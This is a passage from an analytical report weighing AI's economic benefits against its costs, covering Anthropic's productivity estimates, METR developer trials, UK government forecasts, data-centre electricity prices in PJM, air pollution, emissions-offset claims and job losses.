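Anthropic has tried to estimate benefits from how people use AI rather than from what they say it is worth. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) starts with 100,000 conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic then matched the tasks to occupations and their wages, which put the labour cost of an average task at $55.

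To move from single tasks to the whole economy, Anthropic used a standard result called Hulten's theorem, which weights the gain on each task by that task's share of all wages:

annual productivity gain = (1/10) × Σ (occupation's share of wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

The total covers every task in every occupation, counting tasks that did not appear in the conversations as zero. Suppose programmers earn 2 percent of all wages. Claude estimated that they spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI saves 80 percent of the time on that task, the task used to take five times as long, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61. The saving would add 0.02 × 0.23 × 1.61, or about 0.7 percent, to national productivity over the decade that Anthropic allows for AI to reach every workplace. Adding up all the tasks and dividing by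 ten gave 1.8 percent a year, enough to double the growth rate that the United States has had since 2019.

Anthropic compared Claude's estimates of the length of 1,000 software tasks with records of the hours worked. The correlation was 0.44, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This supports Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take, but it doesn't test estimates of time saved. The time saved also depends on work that a transcript can't show, such as checking the output after the conversation ends.

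Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January in response to two criticisms. One was that Claude sometimes fails, so Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate. The other was that the tasks AI doesn't speed up can limit how much faster a whole job gets done. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom. Anthropic used separate data for its consumer app and for the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

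| Assumption | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 points a year |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If workers can instead shift their time towards the tasks where AI helps most, the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before allowing for failures. The same kind of usage data can therefore support estimates from 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on assumptions that the data do not settle. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the whole range, but anyone who quotes only the 1.8-point figure is assuming that Claude never fails.

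Even 0.6 points would be a large gain in output per hour, but that is not the same as net benefit. The calculation assumes that firms invest more as AI spreads, but it doesn't subtract the cost of that investment. It also leaves out effects on people outside the workplace. The result is the same whether a worker uses the saved hour to produce more or her employer cuts her hours and keeps output the same, though the second case may leave her worse off.

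### Do people save as much time as they think?

For a while, the best evidence on this question was a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

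Newer results no longer show that slowdown. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits finished 4 percent faster, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

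So the trials do not show that AI slows programmers down today. The gap between belief and measurement in the 2025 result still matters, because many estimates of AI's benefits rest on what users report. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, and the median respondent said AI made work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain.

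Gains in speed differ from gains in value because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quicker to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but is not very important. If a task costs $55 of labour without AI and $11 with it, which are Anthropic's averages, a person who would have done it anyway gains $44, while a person who does it only because it now costs $11 gains less, perhaps almost nothing. With a straight-line demand curve, the average gain on these extra tasks is half the full saving, or $22. Counting the full $44 for every conversation would therefore overstate the benefit. The 1.8 percent estimate is less exposed to this error because it weights tasks by the time workers ordinarily spend on them.

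*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists believed AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. At $60 an hour over 48 working weeks, that time would be worth about $20,000 a year per scientist. But 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and that the study's participants came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

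A growing backlog makes the $20,000 a doubtful measure of public benefit. If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a month, increasing its staff's ideas from twenty to forty does not double its discoveries. It may still gain something by picking the best ten from a longer list. How much it gains depends on how well the scientists can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them, and a count of hours saved does not measure that.

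### Counting spending and jobs

Google and data-centre trade groups have commissioned economic impact studies, which usually answer a different question: how much business does a project bring to a region or country? The usual tool is an input-output model, built on a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. If d is the new spending and A is that table, total output is

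x = d + Ad + A²d + … = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The first term is the project's own spending, the second is what its suppliers buy, the third is what their suppliers buy, and so on.

Suppose a data centre spends $100 million a year locally, in a region where firms spend 30 cents of each dollar they receive with other local firms. The rounds of spending are $100 million, $30 million, $9 million and so on, which add up to about $143 million, so the multiplier is 1.43. At six jobs per million dollars of output, a study would report that the data centre supports about 860 jobs. Many studies also count the money that these employees spend in local shops. If that raises the 30 cents to 50 cents, the total becomes $200 million and 1,200 jobs.

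These are gross figures. Most of the electricians who wire the data centre would otherwise have wired something else, and the land and capital would have had other uses. If nine in ten of the 860 workers would otherwise have had similar jobs, the project creates about 86 jobs. The model can't be used to estimate that share, because it is based on the assumption that workers and suppliers would otherwise be idle. This is reasonable for a town with high unemployment, but not for a place where builders already have a waiting list.

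Cost-benefit analysis counts the same spending as a cost, as it did with the $25 million that the provider in the earlier example spent on running its service. An impact study would count that $25 million as a contribution to the economy and then multiply it. By that logic, a data centre that needed twice as many people to do the same work would be twice as good for the public. A stadium that bought from the same suppliers would score as well as the data centre, so the result is not evidence about the value of AI. Local officials can still use such a study to plan for housing or school places.

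Companies also commission forecasts of national output. Microsoft publicised one under the headline *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*, but the underlying report, Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, gives that sum as the estimated effect of cloud computing and AI together. Microsoft also cites a "societal" return of more than £5 for every extra £1 that companies spend on digital technologies and skills. That return is economic growth measured by GDP, which does not subtract the harm that production does to outsiders, so it is narrower than "societal" implies.

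### The UK government's £47 billion

Official documents can turn a tentative forecast into a familiar number. When the UK government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, its press release valued the possible gains at "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade. It credited the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with the underlying estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it.

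The IMF had published that estimate as a range in April 2024. According to Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024), the IMF expected AI to raise UK productivity by 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year and make the economy up to 16 percent larger, while worsening income inequality. The government used the top of the range, which it indicated with the words "up to" and "if fully realised". It left out the warning about inequality and the lower end of the range, which would be worth about £28 billion by the same arithmetic.

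The £47 billion seems to be the extra amount by which the economy would grow each year, since ten increases of that size make £470 billion, or about 16 percent of the UK's annual output. On that reading, the average yearly benefit over the decade would be several times larger than £47 billion, and the government's wording understates the forecast it relies on, even though it used the most optimistic version.

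The £47 billion is a productivity forecast converted into pounds, with no costs subtracted. The plan itself, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), recommends mitigating the sustainability and security risks of AI infrastructure but doesn't price them. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, argues that the dangers of investing too little "seem much greater" than those of investing too much, and calls the decision an asymmetric bet. He may be right, but to show it he would have needed to estimate what the country would lose if the bet failed, including the losses of people who live near the new infrastructure or whose work AI takes over.

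A year later, the progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* listed the government's achievements. AI now assisted with 2.4 million NHS chest X-rays, a third of the total, and the government had designated five zones for data centres and committed £2 billion to computing capacity. Any benefit from using AI on the X-rays could be measured if the government reported how many diagnoses came sooner or changed as a result. The £2 billion is a cost, although the report counts it as an achievement.

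*Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, a background paper for the IMF (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), cites a newer estimate of 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year for the UK. Scaling the £47 billion in proportion would reduce it to between £3 billion and £16 billion. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the newer estimate is for total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of both labour and capital. Bellon and colleagues also think current estimates could be too low if AI speeds up innovation. Across the studies they review, the gain after a decade ranges from below 1 percent to 35 percent, so the choice of study affects the headline figure more than anything a government does with the number afterwards.

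### Benefits to people who never use AI

There is a strong argument that published totals are far too low, although everything so far might suggest that they are too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only about 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. At that rate, an invention that earns its maker $3 billion is worth $100 billion to society, and other people get the remaining $97 billion.

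In many industries, competitors copy a good idea, prices fall, and later inventors build on it without paying, so many of the people who gain have never bought the original product. Suppose a company uses AI to find a treatment for a rare disease. The patients may never have used a chatbot, so a survey of AI users would miss their gain. Anthropic's productivity estimate would miss it too, because the method leaves out any acceleration of science. The same goes for a shopper who pays less because a supplier used AI to cut waste, or for anyone who benefits if AI helps another industry reduce its emissions.

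If AI follows the earlier pattern, these omitted gains could be larger than any of the totals above. A critic who subtracts every harm to third parties from the $172 billion without adding the benefits to them would then be making the same mistake as a developer who leaves out the harms.

Nordhaus's finding doesn't give analysts a simple way to calculate AI's benefits, however. Much of the other 97 percent went to customers through lower prices, and a survey of AI users already counts such gains for its respondents. Analysts also can't estimate AI's benefits by multiplying a company's sales by 33, because the 3 percent is an average over past advances and refers to innovators' profits, whereas much of an AI company's revenue goes to computing and staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the same pattern in AI because their $172 billion estimate far exceeds the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers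 worldwide spent on generative AI in 2025. The comparison shows that users gain much more than they pay, but it leaves out business customers and can't show how much people who don't use AI gain or lose.

The ratio also measures how gains are shared, and a technology that gives nearly all its gains to the public can still do more harm than good. External benefits therefore need the same kind of evidence as external costs. For the rare-disease treatment, an analyst would have to estimate how many patients it helps, how much it improves their health and how much later it would have arrived without AI. She could begin only after the treatment had been tested, and the scientists themselves say the queue for testing is growing.

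## Electricity, air and climate costs of data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, can raise other customers' electricity bills, pollute the air nearby and add to climate change. These harms fall on people who may never use AI, and the usual methods for totalling AI's benefits don't subtract them.

AI is responsible for only part of data centres' electricity, air and climate costs, because data centres also stream video and store files. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, attributes about 15 percent of data centres' electricity use to AI but calls the figure highly uncertain (Joshi, 2026, *The AI Climate Hoax*). The IEA also expects the type of server that AI mostly runs on to account for half the growth in data centres' electricity demand over the following five years, so AI's share of the added demand would be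 much larger than its share of current use.

### How a data centre raises other people's bills

The clearest evidence on bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It normally buys three years ahead, using a forecast of demand. Sellers in an area receive the same price, so a new customer who pushes up that price raises costs for everyone.

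Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, for a total of $10 million a day. Data centres then add 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $150, bringing the total to $15.75 million. Data centres pay $0.75 million of the $5.75 million increase, and existing customers pay the other $5 million for the same capacity as before.

Actual prices have risen much further. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) gives a price of $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. In July 2026, the auction for 2028/29 closed at its $325 price cap and cost $16.4 billion. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of that sum, or 38 percent. He attributed $29.4 billion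 of the $63.6 billion total from the last four auctions to them.

These figures compare auction revenue with and without data centres, so they correspond to the $5.75 million in the example and include what data centres pay for their own capacity. PJM (2026) points out that an auction total is not the total cost to customers, because some have their own plants or long-term contracts and don't pay the auction price.

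Much of the remaining increase is a transfer. The $5 million that other customers lose in the example goes to the owners of power plants, who supply the same capacity as before. Adding the whole $29.4 billion to AI's social cost therefore overstates that cost. The cost to society is the fuel, equipment and labour needed to serve the new demand, plus any greater risk of blackouts. An account of winners and losers should still include the full increase in other customers' bills.

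The price cap protects customers from higher prices but doesn't add power plants, so further demand reduces the safety margin, an effect that prices don't show. The auction for 2027/28 left PJM about 6,520 megawatts short of its reserve target, according to Monitoring Analytics' annual report, summarised in Utility Dive (2026). The July auction also fell short of the reliability standard.

### Paying for data centres that do not exist yet

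Customers are also paying for capacity to meet forecast demand. Utility Dive reported that the market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for centres not yet built. If some of those centres never open, customers will have paid for unneeded capacity.

Demand forecasts can shrink quickly. PJM had planned an extra "backstop" purchase of 6,800 megawatts to cover its shortfall. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts at the bank Jefferies who thought 630 megawatts might be enough after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. Later in November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, warning of billions in unnecessary costs (Howland,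 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### How much of the increase is due to data centres?

Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up 46 percent from a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) calculates that it would have cost $106.05 without data centres' effect on capacity prices. The difference, $10.48, is 9 percent of the wholesale price. If suppliers passed it on evenly, it would add about $9 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month.

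Data centres can't be blamed for the whole 46 percent increase. About two-thirds of it came from the price of energy rather than capacity. In the first half of the year, the largest contributor to higher energy prices was a penalty that PJM applies when power lines are overloaded, and Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM often applied it incorrectly. However, the $10.48 estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026), and that effect could be large.

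Some analysts put more weight on other causes. A study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission describes the combined effect of rising demand, the closure of old plants and the slow arrival of new ones. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM's auction design and estimate that errors in its modelling cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate calls for some caution because their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on energy and data centres.

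These accounts can all be partly right. If prices rose only because data centres increased demand while old plants closed, preventing either change would have prevented the rise. One analyst could correctly attribute the whole increase to data centres and another could correctly attribute it to the closures, but adding their results would count the same money twice.

### When more demand lowers rates

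More demand can also reduce bills, because a new customer helps to pay the grid's large fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and plants and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour carries $100 of fixed cost. If a data centre buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and the fixed costs stay the same, that figure falls to about $83.

| New fixed cost of serving the data centre | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour |
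|---|---|
| None | $83 |
| $200 million a year | $100 |
| $300 million a year | $108 |

Average rates fall if the new fixed cost per unit sold is lower than the existing average:

ΔF / ΔQ < F / Q

F is the existing fixed cost, Q is existing sales, and Δ marks the additions.

*Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases or falling prices, after inflation. On average, a 10 percent increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The researchers cautioned that this pattern might not continue.

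The finding is consistent with the market monitor's. The study ends in 2024, when PJM's capacity price was still below $30 and many grids had spare capacity. Once a grid runs short of capacity, a new customer requires new plants, which may cost more than the old ones. In an auction like PJM's, the new customer also raises the price of existing capacity, so other customers can end up paying more even if the new plants are cheap.

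Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported that data centres had so far been paying their share of costs, but projected that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

A data centre's effect on electricity rates depends on when it uses power as well as how much it uses. A data centre that cuts its use during the few hours of highest demand still helps pay for the grid all year but needs less new capacity. Companies that want credit for lowering rates would have a better case if they committed to such cuts.

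### How regulators divide the cost

Utilities are spending heavily to meet the expected growth in electricity demand. American Electric Power (AEP), which operates in several states, raised its investment plan by 30 percent in October 2026, after contracts with large customers reached 84 gigawatts (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). If those customers use less than expected, a utility may recover the cost from other customers if its regulator approves. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that a household's bill can then rise even though its own use hasn't changed.

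In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP's Ohio subsidiary to create a separate tariff for data centres, which it presented as a safeguard for the utility's other customers (PUCO, 2025). For up to 12 years, large new data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The tariff covers new loads above 25 megawatts, and the earlier minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

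If a company reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40, the new minimum raises the capacity it must pay for from 65 megawatts to 85. The capacity whose cost AEP might try to recover from others falls from 35 megawatts to 15. The rule also makes it expensive to reserve capacity for a project that may never open, which should discourage inflated demand forecasts.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. The Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, argues that the companies' alternative would have shifted more of the cost to residential bills. Manufacturers also objected. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) says that regulators offered no analysis showing that the minimum charges were necessary, and cites a warning from the association's own expert that the tariff could create billions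 of dollars in new costs. Both groups have members' bills to protect, so the useful test will be how other customers' charges change over several years.

Even a perfect tariff for local power lines would not change the regional capacity price, because PJM's auction sets that price for customers across many states. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers, but Bowring told Utility Dive that PJM's current rules make the pledge impossible to keep. He wants data centres to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Canary Media reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed proposals that would force data centres to bring their own supply. Anthropic has promised to cover the price increases its data centres cause, but it faces the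 same difficulty because it would have to reimburse people across the region.

Data centre companies have provided some compensation, on a small scale. Five of them provided $8.4 million for bill relief in AEP's Ohio territory, enough for about 21,000 people at roughly $400 each (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). In the same month, Ohio's regulator ordered AEP Ohio to add further customer protections (Ford, 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*).

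### How air pollution becomes a health cost

Air pollution differs from a higher capacity price because nobody gains what a sick person loses. Data centres pollute the air through the power stations that supply them and through their own gas turbines and backup diesel generators. These release fine particles, as well as gases that form more particles and smog downwind.

To turn the emissions into a cost, analysts first estimate how much they raise pollution in each place. They then apply the added risk of death found in health studies and the value of a statistical life:

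annual cost of deaths = Σ over places (rise in pollution × added risk per unit × usual yearly deaths × value per death)

Suppose a region normally has 10,000 deaths a year, and fine particles rise by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre. If each additional microgram per cubic metre raises the risk of death by 0.6 percent, the increase causes 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.006, or 3, additional deaths a year. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, they cost about $43 million.

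Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Unpaid Toll*, applied this method to American data centres using COBRA, an EPA model for quick estimates of health effects. They projected that by around the end of the decade, data centres' pollution could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year and cost more than $20 billion. Deaths account for nearly all of that cost, since 1,300 deaths valued at $14.2 million each come to $18.5 billion.

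The $20 billion estimate is for rapid growth, and slower growth would reduce it roughly in proportion. Berkeley Lab forecasts that data centres will use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. If $20 billion corresponds to the top of that range, the bottom corresponds to about $11 billion. Local estimates are even less certain. Han and colleagues assumed that Virginia's backup generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, which gave a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the generators emitted the full permitted amount, the cost would be ten times as large.

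The study also covers all data centres, so its total isn't the health cost of AI alone. It assigns each centre the pollution of its regional grid and gives no credit for contracts to buy renewable power. Companies object to this, and their objection is reasonable when a contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. A contract with an existing wind farm changes little, because other plants still have to generate the extra power the data centre uses. COBRA also simplifies how pollution travels, so it is better suited to estimating national totals than effects on a single neighbourhood.

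These are reasons to price the damage as a wide range rather than omit it. EPA now leaves such damage unpriced in its rules on fine particles and ozone.

### The turbines in Memphis

National totals also don't show where the harm falls. Elon Musk's company xAI has powered its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, with dozens of gas turbines since 2024. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) describes the site as part of a majority-Black community that already led the state in emergency visits for asthma. For about a year, most of the turbines had no air-quality permits. The company called them temporary and mounted them on wheels. Environmental lawyers estimated that the turbines could emit more smog-forming nitrogen oxides than the gas power plant across the street. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

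LeFlore works for Better Markets, an advocacy group, and drew on reporting by POLITICO. His account shows that the company imposed a risk on its neighbours, but not how many people became ill because of it. The asthma rate was already high before the turbines arrived, so it isn't evidence of their effect, though it does suggest that extra pollution would do more harm there than in a healthier place. To measure the damage, researchers would need air readings from before and after the turbines started, and from comparable areas further away.

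A permit limits what a plant may emit, but pollution below the limit can still make people ill. A company's report that it complies with its permits is evidence that its emissions are legal, but a cost-benefit account should still include the harm they cause.

### Water and tax exemptions

Water use varies so much among data centres that a national total is not very informative. Virginia's auditors found that most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The effect on a community depends on whether its water is scarce and who pays for new pipes. A data centre that uses little water overall can still cause problems if it uses it during a drought.

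Tax exemptions are mainly transfers from other taxpayers to the companies. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and the auditors estimated that the state recovered about 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up. The state has to cover the shortfall by raising other taxes or cutting public services. Virginia may still come out ahead if the exemption attracts enough investment, but the country as a whole gains little if the same centre would otherwise have been built in Ohio. The same objection applies to a study that credits the project with supporting thousands of jobs.

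### Claims that AI will cut emissions

Data centres' greenhouse gas emissions harm people worldwide, and regulators can price each tonne using an estimate called the social cost of carbon. Joshi cites an estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that AI caused between 32.6 million and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. Technology companies often respond to such figures by saying that AI could cut emissions elsewhere by running power grids, factories or buildings more efficiently.

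Joshi, an analyst and climate advocate, reviewed eight prominent documents from Google, Microsoft, the IEA and academic researchers and found 154 claims that an AI application reduces emissions. He classified each claim by the type of AI and the evidence cited.

| Evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic work | 26% |
| Company publications | 29% |
| Media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
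| None | 36% |

Only four of the 154 claims concerned consumer generative AI, such as general chatbots. One of these was Microsoft's statement that GitHub Copilot helps developers write code up to 55 percent faster, which is not evidence of lower emissions. The other 150 claims concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that predicts wind power or finds suitable roofs in aerial photographs.

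Some of the sources were very weak. Google repeatedly cited research suggesting that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had based it on experience with clients. Even the IEA, in one case, relied on a construction company's website for the claim that AI tools can avoid up to half of material waste.

Joshi acknowledges on his website that environmental groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth US, supported the study. He published his data, so others can check his coding. But the main figure of 97 percent depends partly on his definitions, because his "traditional" category includes narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, and claims whose type was unclear.

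Counting claims also gives a small efficiency gain the same weight as a change to a national power grid, and a claim without a citation may still be true. Joshi found that the documents gave poor evidence for their claims, which is a serious criticism of anyone who relies on them to justify new data centres. But he also concludes that the case for a net climate benefit lacks any credible basis. His count can't establish that, because it left out the models the IEA and others used to calculate one.

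### The companies' case and the IEA's conditions

The companies base their case largely on those models. Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, argued in *Nature* that AI's development would, on balance, reduce emissions and speed up climate action, citing the IEA and a study by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues.

The IEA's report *Energy and AI* (2025) contains a comparison that favours AI. It estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or around 5 percent of energy-related emissions. It projected that data centres' electricity use would cause about 300 million tonnes of emissions that year, or up to 500 million if demand grew faster. On these figures, the savings would exceed the emissions if the world achieved more than about 21 percent of the potential cuts, or 36 percent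 with faster growth.

The IEA estimated that AI tools could save 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions if many industries adopted them, but it did not predict that they would. Those industries would need data, digital equipment, skilled staff and suitable regulation. The IEA warned that nothing then under way would ensure such wide adoption, and that the effect could be marginal without the right conditions. A company that quotes the figure without these conditions is comparing a possible saving with emissions that are already occurring.

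### Crediting one technology with another's savings

Even if the projected emissions savings are fully achieved, they don't justify every kind of AI. If a tool that predicts wind farm output saves 100 tonnes of emissions and causes 1, while a chatbot saves 2 and causes 40, the two together reduce emissions even though the chatbot increases them.

| System | Saved | Caused | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
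| Wind forecasting | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Chatbot | 2 | 40 | −38 |
| Both together, called "AI" | 102 | 41 | 61 |

The total of 61 is correct but a poor argument for the chatbot, because the forecasting tool alone would save 99. Joshi compares this reasoning to a maker of private jets that calls its product "transport" and claims credit for bicycles. He cites scenarios from the equipment company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030, so the distinction between the two could matter a great deal.

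Counting the forecasting tool's savings against the chatbot's emissions would be fair if those savings depended on the chatbot. A shared brand name or label doesn't establish that dependence, but a company might show that chatbot revenue pays for its climate research, or that the forecasting tool needs chips that exist only because of demand for chatbots. The company could then credit the chatbot with whatever savings would disappear without it. In the example, that credit would have to exceed 38 of the tool's 99 tonnes to offset the chatbot's emissions.

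A chatbot can also be worthwhile without offsetting its emissions. If its value to users exceeds all its other costs by $20,000, and each of the 38 tonnes of emissions does $200 of damage, the net gain is still $12,400.

### Counting only the savings AI causes

A saving should count only if it would not have happened anyway. Google's 2025 environmental report linked 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions to its Solar API, a tool that helps companies plan rooftop solar panels. It compared this saving with the about 1,000 tonnes emitted by running the tool. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes were the savings from all the panels installed with the tool's help. Many buyers would presumably have installed panels without it.

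Google worded the claim carefully, writing that the tool would "help enable partners" to cut emissions. The tool may well be good for the climate, since it would offset its own emissions if it caused even one in 6,000 of the tonnes saved. But if it caused 1 percent of the savings, its contribution would be 60,000 tonnes rather than 6 million, which matters to anyone comparing the savings with emissions from Google's other products.

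Rebound effects can shrink a genuine saving. When a technology makes an activity cheaper, people do more of it. Suppose AI route planning reduces the fuel and cost of each delivery by 10 percent, and customers respond by ordering 5 percent more deliveries. Total fuel use becomes 0.90 × 1.05, or 94.5 percent of the old level. The saving is 5.5 percent, so rebound has removed 45 percent of it. In general:

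net saving = expected saving × (1 − rebound)

If rebound exceeds 100 percent, emissions rise. People may also spend the money they save on something else that pollutes, and oil companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. The extra deliveries still benefit the people who order them, so a full account should include that benefit as well as the lost emissions savings.

Good evidence for an offset would therefore measure what changes because of one specific AI system. A company could install AI controls in a random half of several hundred similar buildings and compare the two halves' metered energy use for a year or two. The meters would capture any rebound in energy use inside the buildings, but not energy used elsewhere because of how the owners spent the money they saved. The company could then subtract the emissions from training and running the system and making its hardware. To claim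 that the savings offset a different product's emissions, it would also have to show that the savings depend on that product.

Companies already have good means of producing the figures needed to weigh AI's environmental harms against its benefits. Google has published an estimate of the energy used by a single text query to its chatbot, but Joshi found that none of Google, Microsoft and Meta disclosed how much of its growth in energy demand came from AI.

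## Costs to workers, shared knowledge and computer security

AI can also harm people who live far from any data centre. It can put workers out of a job, leave other people to check machine-written text, draw contributors away from public websites and expose a company's customers to hackers. As with electricity bills, some of these losses are transfers, but idle time, retraining and damage to shared resources are net losses because they bring no matching gain to anyone else.

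Suppose a translator charges $500 for a job, and an AI tool can do it equally well for $50, which is also what the tool costs to run. If she keeps the customer by cutting her price to $300, she loses $200 and the customer gains $200, so the total doesn't change. If the customer switches to the tool, he saves $450. She loses $500 of income but gets her time back, and the result for society depends on how she uses it:

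net gain = value of her time in its next use − cost of the AI − cost of retraining

| What the translator does next | Value of her time | Her loss | Customer's saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds other work at once | $400 | $100 | $450 | $350 |
| Finds other work after $200 of retraining | $400 | $300 | $450 | $150 |
| Stays unemployed | $30 | $470 | $450 | −$20 |

Faivre and Cen also discuss the payroll taxes that governments lose when AI replaces workers. Analysts should not count this loss twice. If $100 of the translator's $500 would have gone to tax, she loses $400 and the government loses $100, so the total loss is still $500.

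Price changes are not always harmless to the total benefit. Bayraktar (2026) notes in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* that they can make an economy less efficient when people can't insure themselves against risk. A translator, for example, can't buy insurance against her profession losing its value. Bayraktar's model does not measure that inefficiency, but in it the effects of automation depend heavily on who owns the gains and whether workers can move up. Automation lowers long-run consumption in one of his scenarios and raises it in the other, and he places the United States near the boundary between them.

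### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the policy group RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that there would have been about 33.4 million of these jobs if employment had kept growing at its 2005 to 2019 pace, but there were 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were mostly not hiring, rather than laying people off.

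This is weak evidence about AI, because a departure from a trend doesn't show what caused it. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The size of the gap also depends on which years are used to set the trend. Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, used growth from 2015 to 2019 in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and found a gap twice as large, though his group of office sectors may differ somewhat.

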